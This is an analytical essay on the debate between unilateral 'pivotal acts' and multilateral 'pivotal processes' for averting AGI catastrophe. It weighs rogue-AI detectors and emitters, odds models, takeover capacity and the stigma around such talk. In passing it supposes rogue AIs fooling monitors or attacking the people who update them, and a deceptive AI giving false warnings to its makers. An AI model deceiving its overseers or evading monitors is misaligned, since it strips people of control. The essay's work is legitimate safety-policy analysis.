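Yudkowsky's reply in the comments consisted mostly of sarcastic questions. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs had rewritten all the software so that nobody could break in, even by exploiting physical flaws in the chips. He asked how the global dictatorship running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring. He also asked whether AI drones would kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones.

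Yudkowsky added the dictatorship and the drones. Critch had described several states and companies each doing part of the work, and nothing in his example requires a world government. But the question about refusal is a good one however many governments take part. The immune system doesn't cover an uncooperative country that is free to run whatever it likes. If the others may fire an emitter at that country's computers, they are using force against a state that never agreed to it, which is much of what made the pivotal act frightening.

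Yudkowsky then made the more general charge that plans sound less scary when people leave them vague. He referred Critch to George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which attacks politicians for using vague words to hide brutal policies.

The charge of vagueness counts against the part of the essay that Critch wanted to defend. He called his example simplified and asked readers not to argue about it, but that request covered only whether the immune system would be enough. He said his subject was how the outcome would come about, and he was just as vague about that. He mentioned designing, building and installing the emitters, but not who decides that an AI has gone rogue, who gives the order to fire, or what happens when two governments disagree. Those details would determine whether the process felt like law enforcement or like an attack.

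As another commenter understood the disagreement, Critch believed that some route to a pivotal outcome stays within the Overton window, and Yudkowsky was pointing out that the immune system isn't such a route. The commenter added a stronger version, that any route that would work in practice includes something most people would find outrageous. Yudkowsky's questions support the claim about the immune system fairly well, but the stronger claim would need an argument covering every possible process, which he didn't give in his comment.

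### Recognizing a rogue AI

The longest technical discussion under the essay began with Yudkowsky's question about security. The commenter anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career working on hardware and software systems, thought Yudkowsky was making security sound too hopeless. Researchers keep publishing alarming attacks on computer chips, but most work only under narrow conditions. The commenter said that after eight years nobody knew of a real attack using Rowhammer, the chip flaw Yudkowsky had mentioned. A machine that runs only fixed code, checks itself against duplicates and accepts very few kinds of message can be extremely hard to break into, and people can build one without superhuman AI.

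That makes the secure half of the immune system more believable, at least for specialised equipment such as satellites. The half that shuts down rogue AIs is harder. As another commenter pointed out, a detector can't refuse unfamiliar messages, because its job is to inspect them. So it has to read material that a hostile AI may have written to fool it.

In reply, anonymousaisafety sketched a design in which many simple machines inspect the traffic and report to a well-protected central machine, and people review every alarm before anything fires. The sketch led anonymousaisafety to a more basic worry than hacking, that even a detector nobody tampers with will sometimes wrongly flag a system or miss one it should flag. If it makes either mistake too often, it may not be worth building.

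False alarms matter more when the response is destructive. Suppose the network checks a million computing sites once a day. If it wrongly flags one site in a million, it will destroy a harmless site every day on average. Reducing that to about one every three years would require an error rate of one in a billion checks. The commenter also asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, and compared firing an emitter at it to launching a missile. Having people review the alarms would help, but it takes time, and a rogue AI might use that time to spread.

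The commenter who had raised the problem of hostile messages then argued that an imprecise detector would shut down nearly everything if it acted quickly and let rogue AIs get past if it acted slowly. A precise detector that nobody updated would have to recognize AIs that didn't exist when its makers finished it. If they kept updating it, every update could introduce a mistake, and a rogue AI could attack the people writing the updates instead of the detector. Both commenters doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour that a machine could look for.

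People may have trouble with this too. In an exercise using RAND's *Infinite Potential* platform, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

These difficulties would arise with or without a pivotal process, because a single institution that built the immune system would need the same detector and face the same errors. Spreading the work over many countries might even help if an emitter fired only when several independent detectors agreed. But each detector would have its own staff and updates, so attackers would have more targets.

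### What would make the world safe

Even if the detector worked, the immune system might not be enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steve Byrnes (2022) argued that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect people from a bad one, partly because attack may be easier than defence and partly because people might not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. He thought better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to solve this. The measures he thought might work were extreme, such as building a massive defence system or forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI. Critch's emitters would probably count as a massive defence system, which makes them harder to present as a moderate alternative.

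One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought the debate should be about particular outcomes, because a single act and a process may be able to reach quite different ones. If nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, it is easy to see why the world is safe from one. The commenter couldn't see how a process would bring that about, and wasn't convinced that the immune system was achievable or would be enough. If no process leads to an outcome that would work, it doesn't matter that processes are safer and easier in general.

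The immune system example shows that a change can be enormous without one actor having to make it, so the size of the necessary change doesn't by itself prove the need for a single decisive actor. But the example can't show that any real process would save the world, because Critch assumed that the outcome would be good enough and didn't say how the participants would reach it.

Another commenter suggested a simpler goal, that nobody build an autonomous AGI until people have solved alignment. Soares later argued for something similar, a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research, and discussed it on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. If many governments agreed to a freeze and each enforced it at home, it would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense. It is much easier to see how a freeze would reduce the danger than how the immune system would. The governments would still have to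 decide what to do about a country that refused.

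## The case that one actor's plan is likelier to work

John Wentworth doubted that governments would get as far as arguing over a country that refused. Commenting on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he asked how a company's demonstration of frightening AI would lead governments to stop such AI jointly, when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also objected that Critch had listed the problems with planning to act alone without comparing them with the problems of the alternative.

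### Costs compared with what?

Wentworth said that anyone who prefers the joint route has to defend at least one of two claims: that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for a unilateral act wouldn't reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a multilateral one. He expected most people on Critch's side to hold the second. He disagreed because he thought getting all the major governments to carry out something that actually works is far harder than getting one group to do it, even after allowing for the trouble Critch predicted.

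Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years spent intending it, and that those years do harm whether or not the act ever happens.

Wentworth saw the argument but thought his point stood, because Critch still hadn't compared the two aims. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of pulling off a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude" (at least a hundredfold), even after accounting for everyone else's reactions, and that this far outweighs the other considerations. He gave no working for this estimate, and Critch gave none for the opposite view. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch called the joint route safer and more practical but didn't estimate its chances.

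Wentworth also thought a good enough pivotal act would clearly be right. Another commenter had compared pivotal acts to releasing a harmless virus engineered to make people support a ban on risky virus research. Wentworth thought a fairer comparison was a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. If it were feasible and worked as advertised, he thought releasing it would obviously be right, because approval and distribution through the ordinary medical system would take at least a decade, and people would be dying of viruses meanwhile.

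The example shows that waiting for permission can kill people. But it assumes that the virus works as claimed, and much of Critch's worry was that an impatient team would have to judge that for itself. It also leaves out the years in which other countries might find out that somebody was building a virus to infect the whole world.

### Putting numbers on it

One commenter, who thought both men had a point, had not seen anyone do the maths on how the arguments balance. A rough version needs four quantities:

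- b is the chance that humanity survives if nobody brings about a pivotal change.
- u is the chance that a unilateral effort succeeds.
- m is the chance that a multilateral effort succeeds.
- h is the amount by which intending a unilateral act lowers b, through racing and fear.

If an effort succeeds, humanity survives. If a multilateral effort fails, humanity still has its original chance b, but after a failed unilateral effort it has only b − h. The overall chances of survival are therefore:

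Unilateral: u + (1 − u)(b − h)

Multilateral: m + (1 − m)b

The inputs below are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison works for a pessimist and an optimist.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| b (survival with no pivotal change) | 2% | 70% |
| u (unilateral success) | 5% | 5% |
| m (multilateral success) | 0.05% | 10% |
| h (harm from the intention) | 2 points | 10 points |
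| **Survival, unilateral effort** | **5%** | **62%** |
| **Survival, multilateral effort** | **2.05%** | **73%** |

The pessimist should back the unilateral effort, even though intending to act alone removes any chance of surviving by other means. The multilateral effort does no harm, but it adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of survival. The optimist should back the multilateral effort, and would rather do nothing than try to act alone, since doing nothing gives a 70% chance of survival.

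A chance of survival can't fall below zero, so h can't be larger than b. Racing and fear can lower the pessimist's estimate of survival by at most two percentage points. For someone who puts the chance of ruin above 90%, as Soares did, the limit is less than ten points. This probably explains why Critch's list of harms moved some readers so little. They could agree with every item and still think the harms hardly mattered.

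But Wentworth's hundredfold advantage settles the matter only for someone who shares that pessimism. Suppose an optimist accepts the pessimist's figure for m, so that a unilateral effort is a hundred times as likely to succeed as a multilateral one. The multilateral effort still gives about a 70% chance of survival, against 62% for the unilateral one. The ratio is large because the multilateral effort has almost no chance of success, but the unilateral effort's chance is still only 5%, and an optimist puts a much larger chance of survival at risk by acting alone. Any h above about 1.6 points makes that the worse choice.

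Critch also predicted distrust inside the team and rash use of the technology, which the limit on h doesn't cover. Both would lower u by making the unilateral effort itself more likely to fail. If they cut the pessimist's u from 5% to 2%, acting alone loses its advantage.

### Bensinger's four reasons

The formula doesn't count what is lost if a multilateral effort fails, and Rob Bensinger thought that loss could be very large. In his comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he said people should obviously choose a process if a search through all the options showed it was the most likely to succeed. But he objected to ruling out single acts before the search began, and gave four reasons.

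He guessed that something local, discrete and act-like would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting all the GPUs. He was also unsure which paths would work, and thought the problem was already so constrained that people shouldn't narrow their options further. Someone who doubts the first reason can still accept the second. But most of the harms Critch describes come from building a company around a pivotal act, rather than from examining it as an option.

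His third reason was that favoring processes would encourage plans like Rube Goldberg machines, which do a simple job through a long chain of needless steps. With many actors and layers, it becomes hard to see which part is supposed to save the world and where it might fail. If a plan needs ten independent steps to work, and each has a 90% chance, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. Bensinger later stressed that this was a matter of degree and one drawback among others. It is a fair criticism of the immune system. But a unilateral act also has many steps, and outsiders can't count them when they happen inside one company or its AI.

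The fourth reason was that extra actors would bring design by committee and delays that doom a promising project. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years after some group learned how to build it, unless a pivotal act or process came first. A delay could make a careful group too late, or lead it to cut corners on safety because it knew it had less time. Suppose such a group has a year before a careless rival catches up, and needs nine months to align its system and three to use it. If partner governments insist on a four-month review, the group must either finish four months late or do nine months of alignment work in five.

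Bensinger was talking about hurdles that aren't crucial for alignment. A review that finds a fatal flaw would be well worth four months, so the case for outside review depends largely on how often reviewers would catch something the builders had missed. Neither Bensinger nor Critch estimated this, though Critch's argument depends on reviewers being useful.

### A gentler act, and a lock that needs a key

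Bensinger also gave an example of a pivotal act he preferred to melting GPUs. People would use an AGI to build fast, accurate simulations of human brains, known as whole-brain emulations, and run thousands of copies of their best thinkers. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale.

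Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which defines such acts by their effects a billion years later, discusses a similar case in which fifty researchers think 10,000 times faster than normal. They could do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks. They would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they would have far more time than anyone else to check their work.

Other commenters doubted whether emulations could come early enough. If a computer can run a human mind, AI can do at least as much as that mind, so whoever can build emulations may already have AI well beyond the human level. Another commenter thought it would be hard to get a limited AI to do neuroscience well. The emulations would also need a way to stop a project that ignored them. If they broke into its computers to do this, they would be using force in Critch's sense, though on a much smaller scale.

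A commenter who disagreed with Bensinger suggested that people who think doom is nearly certain will naturally favour acts with very uncertain results. The pessimist in the table, who has little to lose, reasons somewhat like that. Bensinger said this was the wrong way to think about pivotal acts. He thought a good outcome depends on getting many particular things right, so he compared a pivotal act to a "very specific key" for a very specific lock. If a pivotal act is one of those things, adding more governments to a plan that lacks one won't help.

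The same picture is discouraging for an actor who moves without the right key. Bensinger thought a large majority of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying out a pivotal act. He put the chance that processes would be what saved the future, if it was saved, at only about 2% to 5%. Because these estimates assume the future is saved, he could hold them even if he thought there was very little hope of that.

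### People who find themselves able to act

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed that good people shouldn't found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but should take the opportunity if they happen to get it. His argument doesn't require anyone to be pessimistic now. Very few possible futures put a given team in that position. A team that could build an AI able to destroy all competing projects would know that powerful AI has arrived, that others are probably close behind, and that existing regulation wasn't enough, since it didn't stop the team itself.

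All of this should change the team's estimates. Suppose the optimist from the table is running the team and lowers b from 70% to 20%, raises u from 5% to 50%, and leaves m and h unchanged. Acting alone then gives a 55% chance of survival, and the multilateral effort gives 28%. Somebody could therefore consistently agree with Critch today and with Wentworth when the team has to decide.

Another commenter imagined an extreme version. The first AGI is aligned and waiting for instructions, and it tells its makers that the second project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. Governments can't negotiate anything in a day. If the makers have good reason to believe the warning, waiting seems hard to justify. But a deceptive AI would have a strong incentive to give the same warning.

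One person replied to Alexander that a careful reasoner would have learned most of this long before the AI was finished. They also pointed out that an AI might be able to disable its competitors merely by being good at finding software flaws, which wouldn't show that AI was advancing especially fast. In that case, the team should revise its estimates less and might have time to ask for help.

A commenter on the EA Forum went further than Alexander, wanting AGI organisations to take a pivotal act seriously earlier and make it more central to their planning. They were more confident that the first AGI systems would be capable enough for one, though they treated aligning those systems as a separate problem. They argued that failing to plan this way just because the strategy sounds extreme would mean giving up in advance on every future in which early AGI is very powerful. They cited mutually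 assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, as a precedent for meeting an extreme new weapon with an extreme strategy.

The precedent is a good reason to consider strange strategies, but it doesn't favour acting alone, because neither side disarmed the other. A closer parallel would be an American attack on the Soviet bomb programme before 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but no such attack took place.

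Earlier planning would also lose much of the appeal of Alexander's version. If nobody sets out to perform a pivotal act, rivals have fewer years to fear that someone intends to. But Bensinger thought disaster was much more likely if people rushed into such an act at the last minute than if they had spent decades thinking about it. Alexander's norm would work best if somebody other than the AGI developers did most of the thinking beforehand.

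### Ending the danger without choosing the future

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares argued that although one group may have to act, it doesn't have to decide everything that follows. He would have preferred a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration, but since there wasn't one, he thought the job of preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be closest to it. He had little faith in a committee, given how poorly he thought committees run things today.

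Soares wanted the group to end the acute risk period, and with it the time pressure, before anyone made a lasting decision about the future. He thought the group should hand over the larger questions only after that. To show why no present-day society should settle those questions for good, he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had made their own moral views permanent two thousand years ago.

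He was fairly hopeful about the second stage, partly because humanity has a good record of solving hard scientific problems and would no longer be in a hurry. He also thought that a group able to align an AGI and end the danger without killing everyone would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would tend to be willing to give the power away. As far as he knew, all serious alignment researchers were already trying to work out how to avoid deciding the future themselves.

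That may be true of the researchers, but they might not be the ones in charge. Investors or a government could own the machine, and a chief executive could overrule the people who aligned it. Two of OpenAI's founders came to worry that a third might become an AGI dictator, even though the organisation existed partly to avoid such a dictatorship. An organisation strong enough to stop every AGI project would also be strong enough to break a promise to step aside, and Soares didn't describe anything that would make it keep that promise.

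His plan also depends on the danger having a recognizable end. If the group has to keep suppressing AGI projects for decades, it will need to hold its power that long and make decisions every year that look a lot like governing.

### What happens the next morning

One commenter said they had never understood what the successful team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. They expected every government to regard the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. The governments would then rebuild the chip factories and carry on, with more hostility and more reason to race. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat every military in the world. The team would then have to take over the existing governments or persuade them to go along. Otherwise, society might collapse.

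The commenter thought that building an AI able to do all that safely wouldn't be much easier than solving alignment completely. This objection threatens the whole strategy, because a pivotal act was supposed to need only a limited AI with a narrow task. The commenter concluded that acting alone was not obviously easier than convincing governments.

A defender agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be a pivotal act, since something would have to stop people from making more, but didn't think this strictly required military strength. An AGI might win governments over with propaganda, or the machines that destroyed the GPUs might be very hard to get rid of and otherwise do almost nothing. The defender didn't mean these as realistic plans. The critic answered that control through propaganda was still a form of world government, and that people would find ways around whatever definition of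 a GPU the machines used. The critic added that if the strategy was workable, somebody should be able to name one version with a real chance of success. MIRI might have had a plan it considered too dangerous to publish, but outsiders also had to consider the possibility that MIRI was fooling itself.

Yudkowsky had put much the same challenge to Critch when he asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the immune system in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The challenge is at least as hard for Yudkowsky's own side to answer, because a company that acts alone starts with the machine and many enemies, while a group of governments can share the work of enforcement and already has police and courts.

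The numerical comparison depends heavily on what happens after the act, because humanity is safe only while the actor stays in control. Suppose the pessimist's 5% is the chance of carrying out the act, and that the actor then has a 5% chance each year of losing control, with fatal results. If it takes twenty years to make the world permanently safe, the chance of lasting success falls to about 1.8%, which is worse than the multilateral effort's 2.05%. If it takes only two years, the chance is 4.5% and acting alone is still better.

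The case for a unilateral act is much stronger if the emergency will be short. Soares thought that humanity's reflection on its long-run future might take little time if emulated humans or aligned AIs did much of the thinking. That reflection would come after the danger had ended, but fast emulations might shorten the emergency too, if some copies worked on alignment while others watched dangerous projects.

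### How long it would take to build

The engineer who expected a nanotechnology factory to reveal the plan also argued that most stories about pivotal acts leave out nearly all the work. In their experience, thinking of a solution was probably less than 1% of the effort, and the rest was building it, finding out why it failed and building it again. A superhuman designer would make fewer mistakes, but contractors would still wire things wrongly and parts would still arrive late. Bulk orders of electronic components normally took 12 to 15 weeks, and the wait for some parts had recently grown to a year or more.

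With three rounds of building and a 15-week wait for parts each time, the team would spend about 45 weeks waiting, or three years if each wait lasted a year. In Yudkowsky's best case, the leading developers would have between three months and two years before AGI spread, so an act that depended on new machinery could easily come too late.

An AI also can't learn everything from documents. The engineer's example was the F-1, the rocket engine that helped send astronauts to the Moon. Workers built each one by hand, and each had quirks that nobody had written down. The engineer doubted that software sabotage would be an easy way round these problems. The sabotage would have to stop every competing project, including those cut off from the internet, and companies with spare equipment could soon start again. The best-known precedent, the computer worm Stuxnet, was probably the work of two countries,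 and by the estimate the engineer cited it destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

Another commenter replied that AI-designed nanotechnology would be more like life than a factory product, since it could copy itself from simple, abundant ingredients. The engineer agreed that the rest would follow once the first such machine existed, but said that somebody still had to build it. Even for mRNA vaccines, where the methods and production lines already existed, Pfizer had been aiming to cut the time for a batch from 15 weeks to 8.

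The engineer accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but claimed that it would first need tools that didn't exist yet, whether it was obeying its makers or had turned against them. If so, the danger would also arrive more slowly than many people feared, and governments would have longer to respond. The delay would be slightly shorter for a rogue AI, though, because it could accept accidents that a team trying to protect people could not.

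Much of the engineer's case was about a company trying to hide from its own government. Another participant pointed out that this part doesn't apply to a state or a state-backed actor. Such an actor could build factories openly and call the work national defence. One commenter could imagine a use for pivotal acts with a powerful government's support, but thought it almost impossible for a medium-sized team to carry one out without starting a nuclear war or destroying the world by accident.

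On the EA Forum version of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a commenter described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone with unlimited political power would need no new technology. Neither is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both. The comparison between u and m therefore seems too simple, because the best plan might be one country with a few allies and a moderately capable AI.

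### Who gives the orders

Some commenters thought the most dangerous part would be having an obedient AI. One of them argued that if an AI can shut down every rival and will take human orders, people will fight over who controls it, before or after it is switched on. The winner is likely to be whoever is most willing to seize power. The first person to break an agreement would take everything, and the others would have no later chance to retaliate.

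The same commenter didn't think a government or a coalition of companies would be safer. Government officials might start by using the AGI to stop more dangerous systems, but they would go on giving it other orders, and eventually someone unwise would be in charge. The objection therefore also applies to Critch's pivotal process if that process ends with several institutions sharing control of one very powerful system. It is weaker against a process in which each country enforces the rules at home with ordinary equipment, because there would be no single machine to capture.

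A defender replied that "we're probably all dead" described every plausible scenario, so the useful comparison was between more and less deadly ones. The defender guessed that in most futures that turn out well, a project manages to align an AGI powerful enough to be dangerous and then uses it for a very limited, concrete task that saves the world. A narrow task would leave people less to fight over if the AI couldn't do much else, but an AI that could hold off every army in the world could probably do much more.

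The formula leaves all of this out because it counts a free world and a permanent dictatorship equally as survival. People who think the dictatorship would be much worse can make the first of the two arguments Wentworth asked for, that a unilateral act is bad enough to justify accepting a higher risk of extinction to avoid one. With the pessimist's original figures, the multilateral effort is the better choice only if they value survival after a unilateral act less than about 41% as much as survival by another route.

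## Whether talk of pivotal acts should be discouraged

A person can believe that no AI company should ever plan a pivotal act and still want people to study what one would involve. Critch's essays were mainly about plans, but they also criticised the way people talked about pivotal acts. Rob Bensinger later said he objected specifically to that criticism. He thought Critch wanted people to shun both the idea and anyone who spoke well of it.

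### Jokes that might not be jokes

Critch wanted to hear less of what he called ambiguous joking, such as the remarks about melting chip factories that people took back when he questioned them. He presumed that some were only exaggerating to make the conversation more exciting or funny. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* he warned that such jokes could "really freak people out" as advanced AI became a reality.

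A joke of this kind can be worded exactly like a serious proposal. Critch was in the room, so he could ask a follow-up question. Someone at a rival lab who hears the remark second-hand can't, and may find it safer to treat it as a threat.

Critch also wanted to answer the dozen or more people who weren't joking when they told him that shutting down other labs was "the only morally right thing for them to do". He called his essay a genuine critique of a view that people genuinely expressed, though he didn't think most people in the community held it.

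His count is weak evidence of how common the view was. It rests on one critic's memory, without names or dates, and he didn't say how many people he had asked, so a dozen could be a large share of them or a tiny one. He also sorted people by how they answered when pressed, and someone who meant it might well have claimed to be joking after seeing his reaction. On the other hand, people can say at a party that labs should use force without any consequences, and Critch didn't report that any of the dozen worked at a lab. His account shows that the position existed, which is enough reason to critique it, but not that anybody was likely to act on it.

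Even some people who defended the advocates' reasoning disliked the advocacy. The EA Forum commenter who thought the advocates were just more pessimistic than Critch also said that urging drastic action on labs one has little influence over could be the "worst of both worlds", because the talk alone could do harm and the people talking couldn't make the action happen.

### Thinking like a villain

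A joke brought the word "villain" into the dispute. The commenter who compared pivotal acts to a virus that makes people support a research ban had added a line adapted from *Star Wars*, about joining the dark side instead of destroying it. John Wentworth replied that this was a central example of "Good Is Dumb", the foolishness of fictional heroes that had led him to advise people to think of themselves as villains. He granted that people could find reasonable grounds for opposing a pivotal act, but he suspected that most people first objected simply because it sounded like a villain's plan.

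The advice was meant to correct for that reaction. Someone who no longer needs to look like a hero can ask whether a plan would save lives before asking how it looks. Another commenter suggested "antihero" instead, since fictional villains are also bad planners whose schemes are overcomplicated and fatally flawed.

When Critch borrowed the word in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he changed its meaning. Wentworth had in mind a person who doesn't mind looking bad while doing good, whereas Critch was worried about an employee who would cross any boundary for a private notion of the greater good. The first person can turn into the second, because the feeling that only a villain would do this is sometimes a correct warning, and someone who practises ignoring it may ignore it even then. But Wentworth's advice was about how to assess a plan, and someone could follow it and still reject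 the plan.

Bensinger used the word "villainous" in a third way when he warned against hastily treating many of the possible strategies as "villainous and not to be talked about". Critch had applied the word to a way of thinking that he didn't want in an AI lab, and had not said that any subject was off limits.

### The 10% argument

To show why stigma would be a mistake even for people who disagreed with him, Bensinger imagined someone with three beliefs:

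1. Humanity probably won't need a pivotal act to avoid an existential catastrophe.
2. There is still a real chance, perhaps 10%, that it will need at least one.
3. A decent number of people misunderstand pivotal acts as evil, even though somebody may have to carry one out to save everyone.

Bensinger argued that this person should promote pivotal processes and try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts. He reasoned that if the subject is too embarrassing to study, nobody will have compared the options or found their flaws by the time humanity needs a pivotal act. He wanted people to prepare to "win in more worlds".

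The three beliefs aren't quite enough for this conclusion, because open discussion might also do harm in the 90% of cases where humanity doesn't need a pivotal act. Suppose discussion raises the chance of survival by d percentage points if an act is needed, and lowers it by c points, by alarming people, if one isn't. At a 10% chance of needing an act, discussion helps overall only if 0.1 × d is greater than 0.9 × c, so d has to be more than nine times c. If the alarm lowers the chance of survival by half a point, the preparation has to raise it by more than 4.5 points. For someone who puts the chance of needing an act at 2%, d has to be more than 49 times c.

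Bensinger assumed that c was small, describing the benefit of stigma as slightly better odds in the cases where no act was necessary. That assumption seems right for scholarship, since a paper comparing ways to monitor AGI projects is unlikely to make a rival lab skip its safety tests. It seems much less safe if the head of a leading lab publicly praises forcible shutdown, because rivals may take the remark as a statement of intent. The 10% argument is therefore a good defence of outsiders studying pivotal acts, but a poor defence of people inside the labs advocating them.

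It also supports Scott Alexander's proposed norm for good people who happen to get the chance to perform a pivotal act, since people can't spread a norm about something they won't discuss.

Bensinger guessed that Critch held roughly the three beliefs on his list, but Critch turned out to be more pessimistic than that. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he estimated humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to control how people use AI. He still opposed pivotal acts because he thought powerful people or institutions usually make extinction more likely when they act as master strategists than when they try to work well as part of society.

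Critch also gave a 15% to 25% chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI, but about 50% from interactions among many AI systems that had each learned to obey their owners. In the second scenario, he imagined people gradually losing control of the world economy and dying from some mixture of pollution, resource depletion and war. Stopping misaligned AGI would not prevent this, so Critch could agree that humanity was in terrible danger and still doubt that it needed the usual sort of pivotal act.

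### What people leave unsaid

Bensinger thought that silence was already a large part of the problem. He thought people who worried about AGI paid too much attention to what sounded respectable and tried to manage each other's attitudes instead of saying what they believed. They also slanted the truth the same way, making AGI sound more like ordinary business and the future more like the past. If some people exaggerated and others played things down, a listener could average them and get close to the truth, but not when everyone leans the same way. Listeners who notice the lack of candour also have less reason to change their minds about anything they hear.

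He recommended speaking as people would in a world that took the danger seriously, in the hope that others would start to do the same. If the best idea sounded bad as a soundbite, he thought people should have longer conversations about it. He thought that making another group afraid to give its real views would add to the same problem.

The main drawback of speaking openly about pivotal acts is that officials and company heads may stop trusting those who do. One LessWrong commenter called "pivotal act" a nice name for building a superweapon, and said people don't like having weapons pointed at them even when the maker says it is for their own good. A minister who hears about melting GPUs from the same people who are asking for a treaty may wonder whether the treaty is a first step towards such an act. But the minister might be angrier if those people kept quiet about the idea and it turned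 up later in an old forum thread.

Events in September 2026 give some support to both sides. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", triggered the panic and drew more than 110 million views.

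Critch was right that talk insiders find routine can badly frighten outsiders. However, the fear led lawmakers and investors to ask why anyone was racing to build such a technology, a question Bensinger would have wanted them to ask. The episode also concerned sincere estimates of danger, and nobody has tested how the public would react to a plan to destroy other people's hardware. People might well direct their anger at the planners instead of the danger.

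Somebody without an AGI might also take talk of force as encouragement, a risk Critch didn't list. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, wrote in *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* (2026) that AI leaders must be open about the risks but should avoid "doomerism", to avoid encouraging further violence. Abrams wanted the discussion to rest on facts, not fear. This is sensible advice about style, but it offers no guidance to people who have looked at the facts and concluded that extinction is likely.

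### An offer to publicise both ideas

A commenter who argued with Bensinger at length thought he had the stigma backwards, at least on LessWrong. In the commenter's view, the wider world would probably be suspicious of many pivotal acts if it paid attention, but many people on LessWrong took the need for sudden, decisive action for granted and dismissed gentler proposals as unworkable or too optimistic. The commenter wanted the general public to consider much weirder solutions, and LessWrong to spend more time on "boring" ones that the world could roughly agree on.

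This was one person's impression, but it is a useful correction, because an idea can be widely accepted on a website and still outrage people in a parliament. Critch's first essay, which argued against pivotal acts, scored 140 points on the site. This suggests that readers didn't shun him for writing it, though people also vote for essays they disagree with.

The commenter guessed that the solution had only a 2% to 5% chance of being a pivotal act planned the way most people on LessWrong imagined. Bensinger's estimate for pivotal processes was about the same, so he proposed a deal. He would talk publicly about processes and encourage people to take them seriously, while stating his low estimate. He hoped that the commenter, Critch and others would do the same for pivotal acts.

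The offer was friendly, and the public would have heard about both ideas with honest odds attached. But Critch would have given up more than Bensinger. Bensinger thought pivotal processes were unlikely to work, but he could recommend studying them without frightening anybody. Critch would have had to advertise pivotal acts, an idea he thought made labs race. He also thought attempting one could do serious harm, which a low estimate of its chance of success would not convey. When he mentioned pivotal acts in May 2023, he restated his opposition and gave no odds that one would save the world.

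### Did Critch ask people to shun anyone?

In the two essays, Critch asked for less ambiguous joking and wrote that humanity shouldn't advocate for a single actor to bring about a pivotal outcome. He labelled one idea "Bad" and called an argument fallacious, but he never asked readers to stop studying pivotal acts or to avoid people who believed in them. His Idea A requires somebody to study how to destroy hardware in an emergency. Bensinger was wrong if he meant that Critch had asked for a taboo.

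He had better grounds for worrying about the effect. An executive who took Critch's thumb-drive warning seriously would be reluctant to hire developers with these views, and a researcher who wanted a job would have good reason to keep quiet about them. That penalizes people for holding an opinion, even if Critch meant only to describe how a willingness to act on it would affect a company. Critch could have reduced the problem by writing that he had no objection to people who merely thought a pivotal act might be necessary.

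### Critch on extremism and vilification

In his later remarks, Critch mostly distinguished between actions and speech. In an EA Forum comment written after the first essay, he welcomed being explicit about the risk of extinction, provided it didn't lead to "extremist actions", and linked to the essay to explain what he meant. If people felt there was no hope of making some group care, he urged them to reconsider, because increasingly frightening technology would make more people willing to listen.

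In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch made an argument about OpenAI that is very close to Bensinger's case against stigmatising believers in pivotal acts. He thought people were criticising OpenAI too much, largely because it was more open than other labs and so offered more to criticise. He thought the criticism would teach companies to be less forthright, so the world would know less about the danger. He also thought it was a bad moment for protests against AI, but he didn't want people to feel "shut-down or clammed-up" by people like him saying so.

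Critch gave Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Meta, as an example of what hostility can do. He remembered many safety advocates being incredibly rude to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020. He thought LeCun's public opinions about AI risk had since become much worse, and that many of those advocates were to blame. This is plausible, but it depends on Critch's judgement of which opinions are good, and LeCun may have had other reasons for his views.

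By March 2026 Critch was asking for more restraint. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, he argued that telling groups they are enemies makes them more likely to become enemies, which raises the risk of a catastrophic conflict. His public example was a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch wrote that even people who never lie and are sure the hostility exists can choose how often and where to mention it. He suggested replying to such posts with a mild remark that they weren't helpful. He called this moderating rather than policing, because he wasn't threatening anyone with social punishment.

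This is closer to what Bensinger had feared four years earlier, since it asks people to weigh the effects of a true statement before making it. A single mild remark is a small burden, but someone who receives fifty of them may feel shunned. One commenter thought that such weighing would distort discussion of important facts, such as the relationship between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic. Some plans for governing AI assume that the heads of the companies can work together, and the people writing those plans need to know if the two men are enemies.

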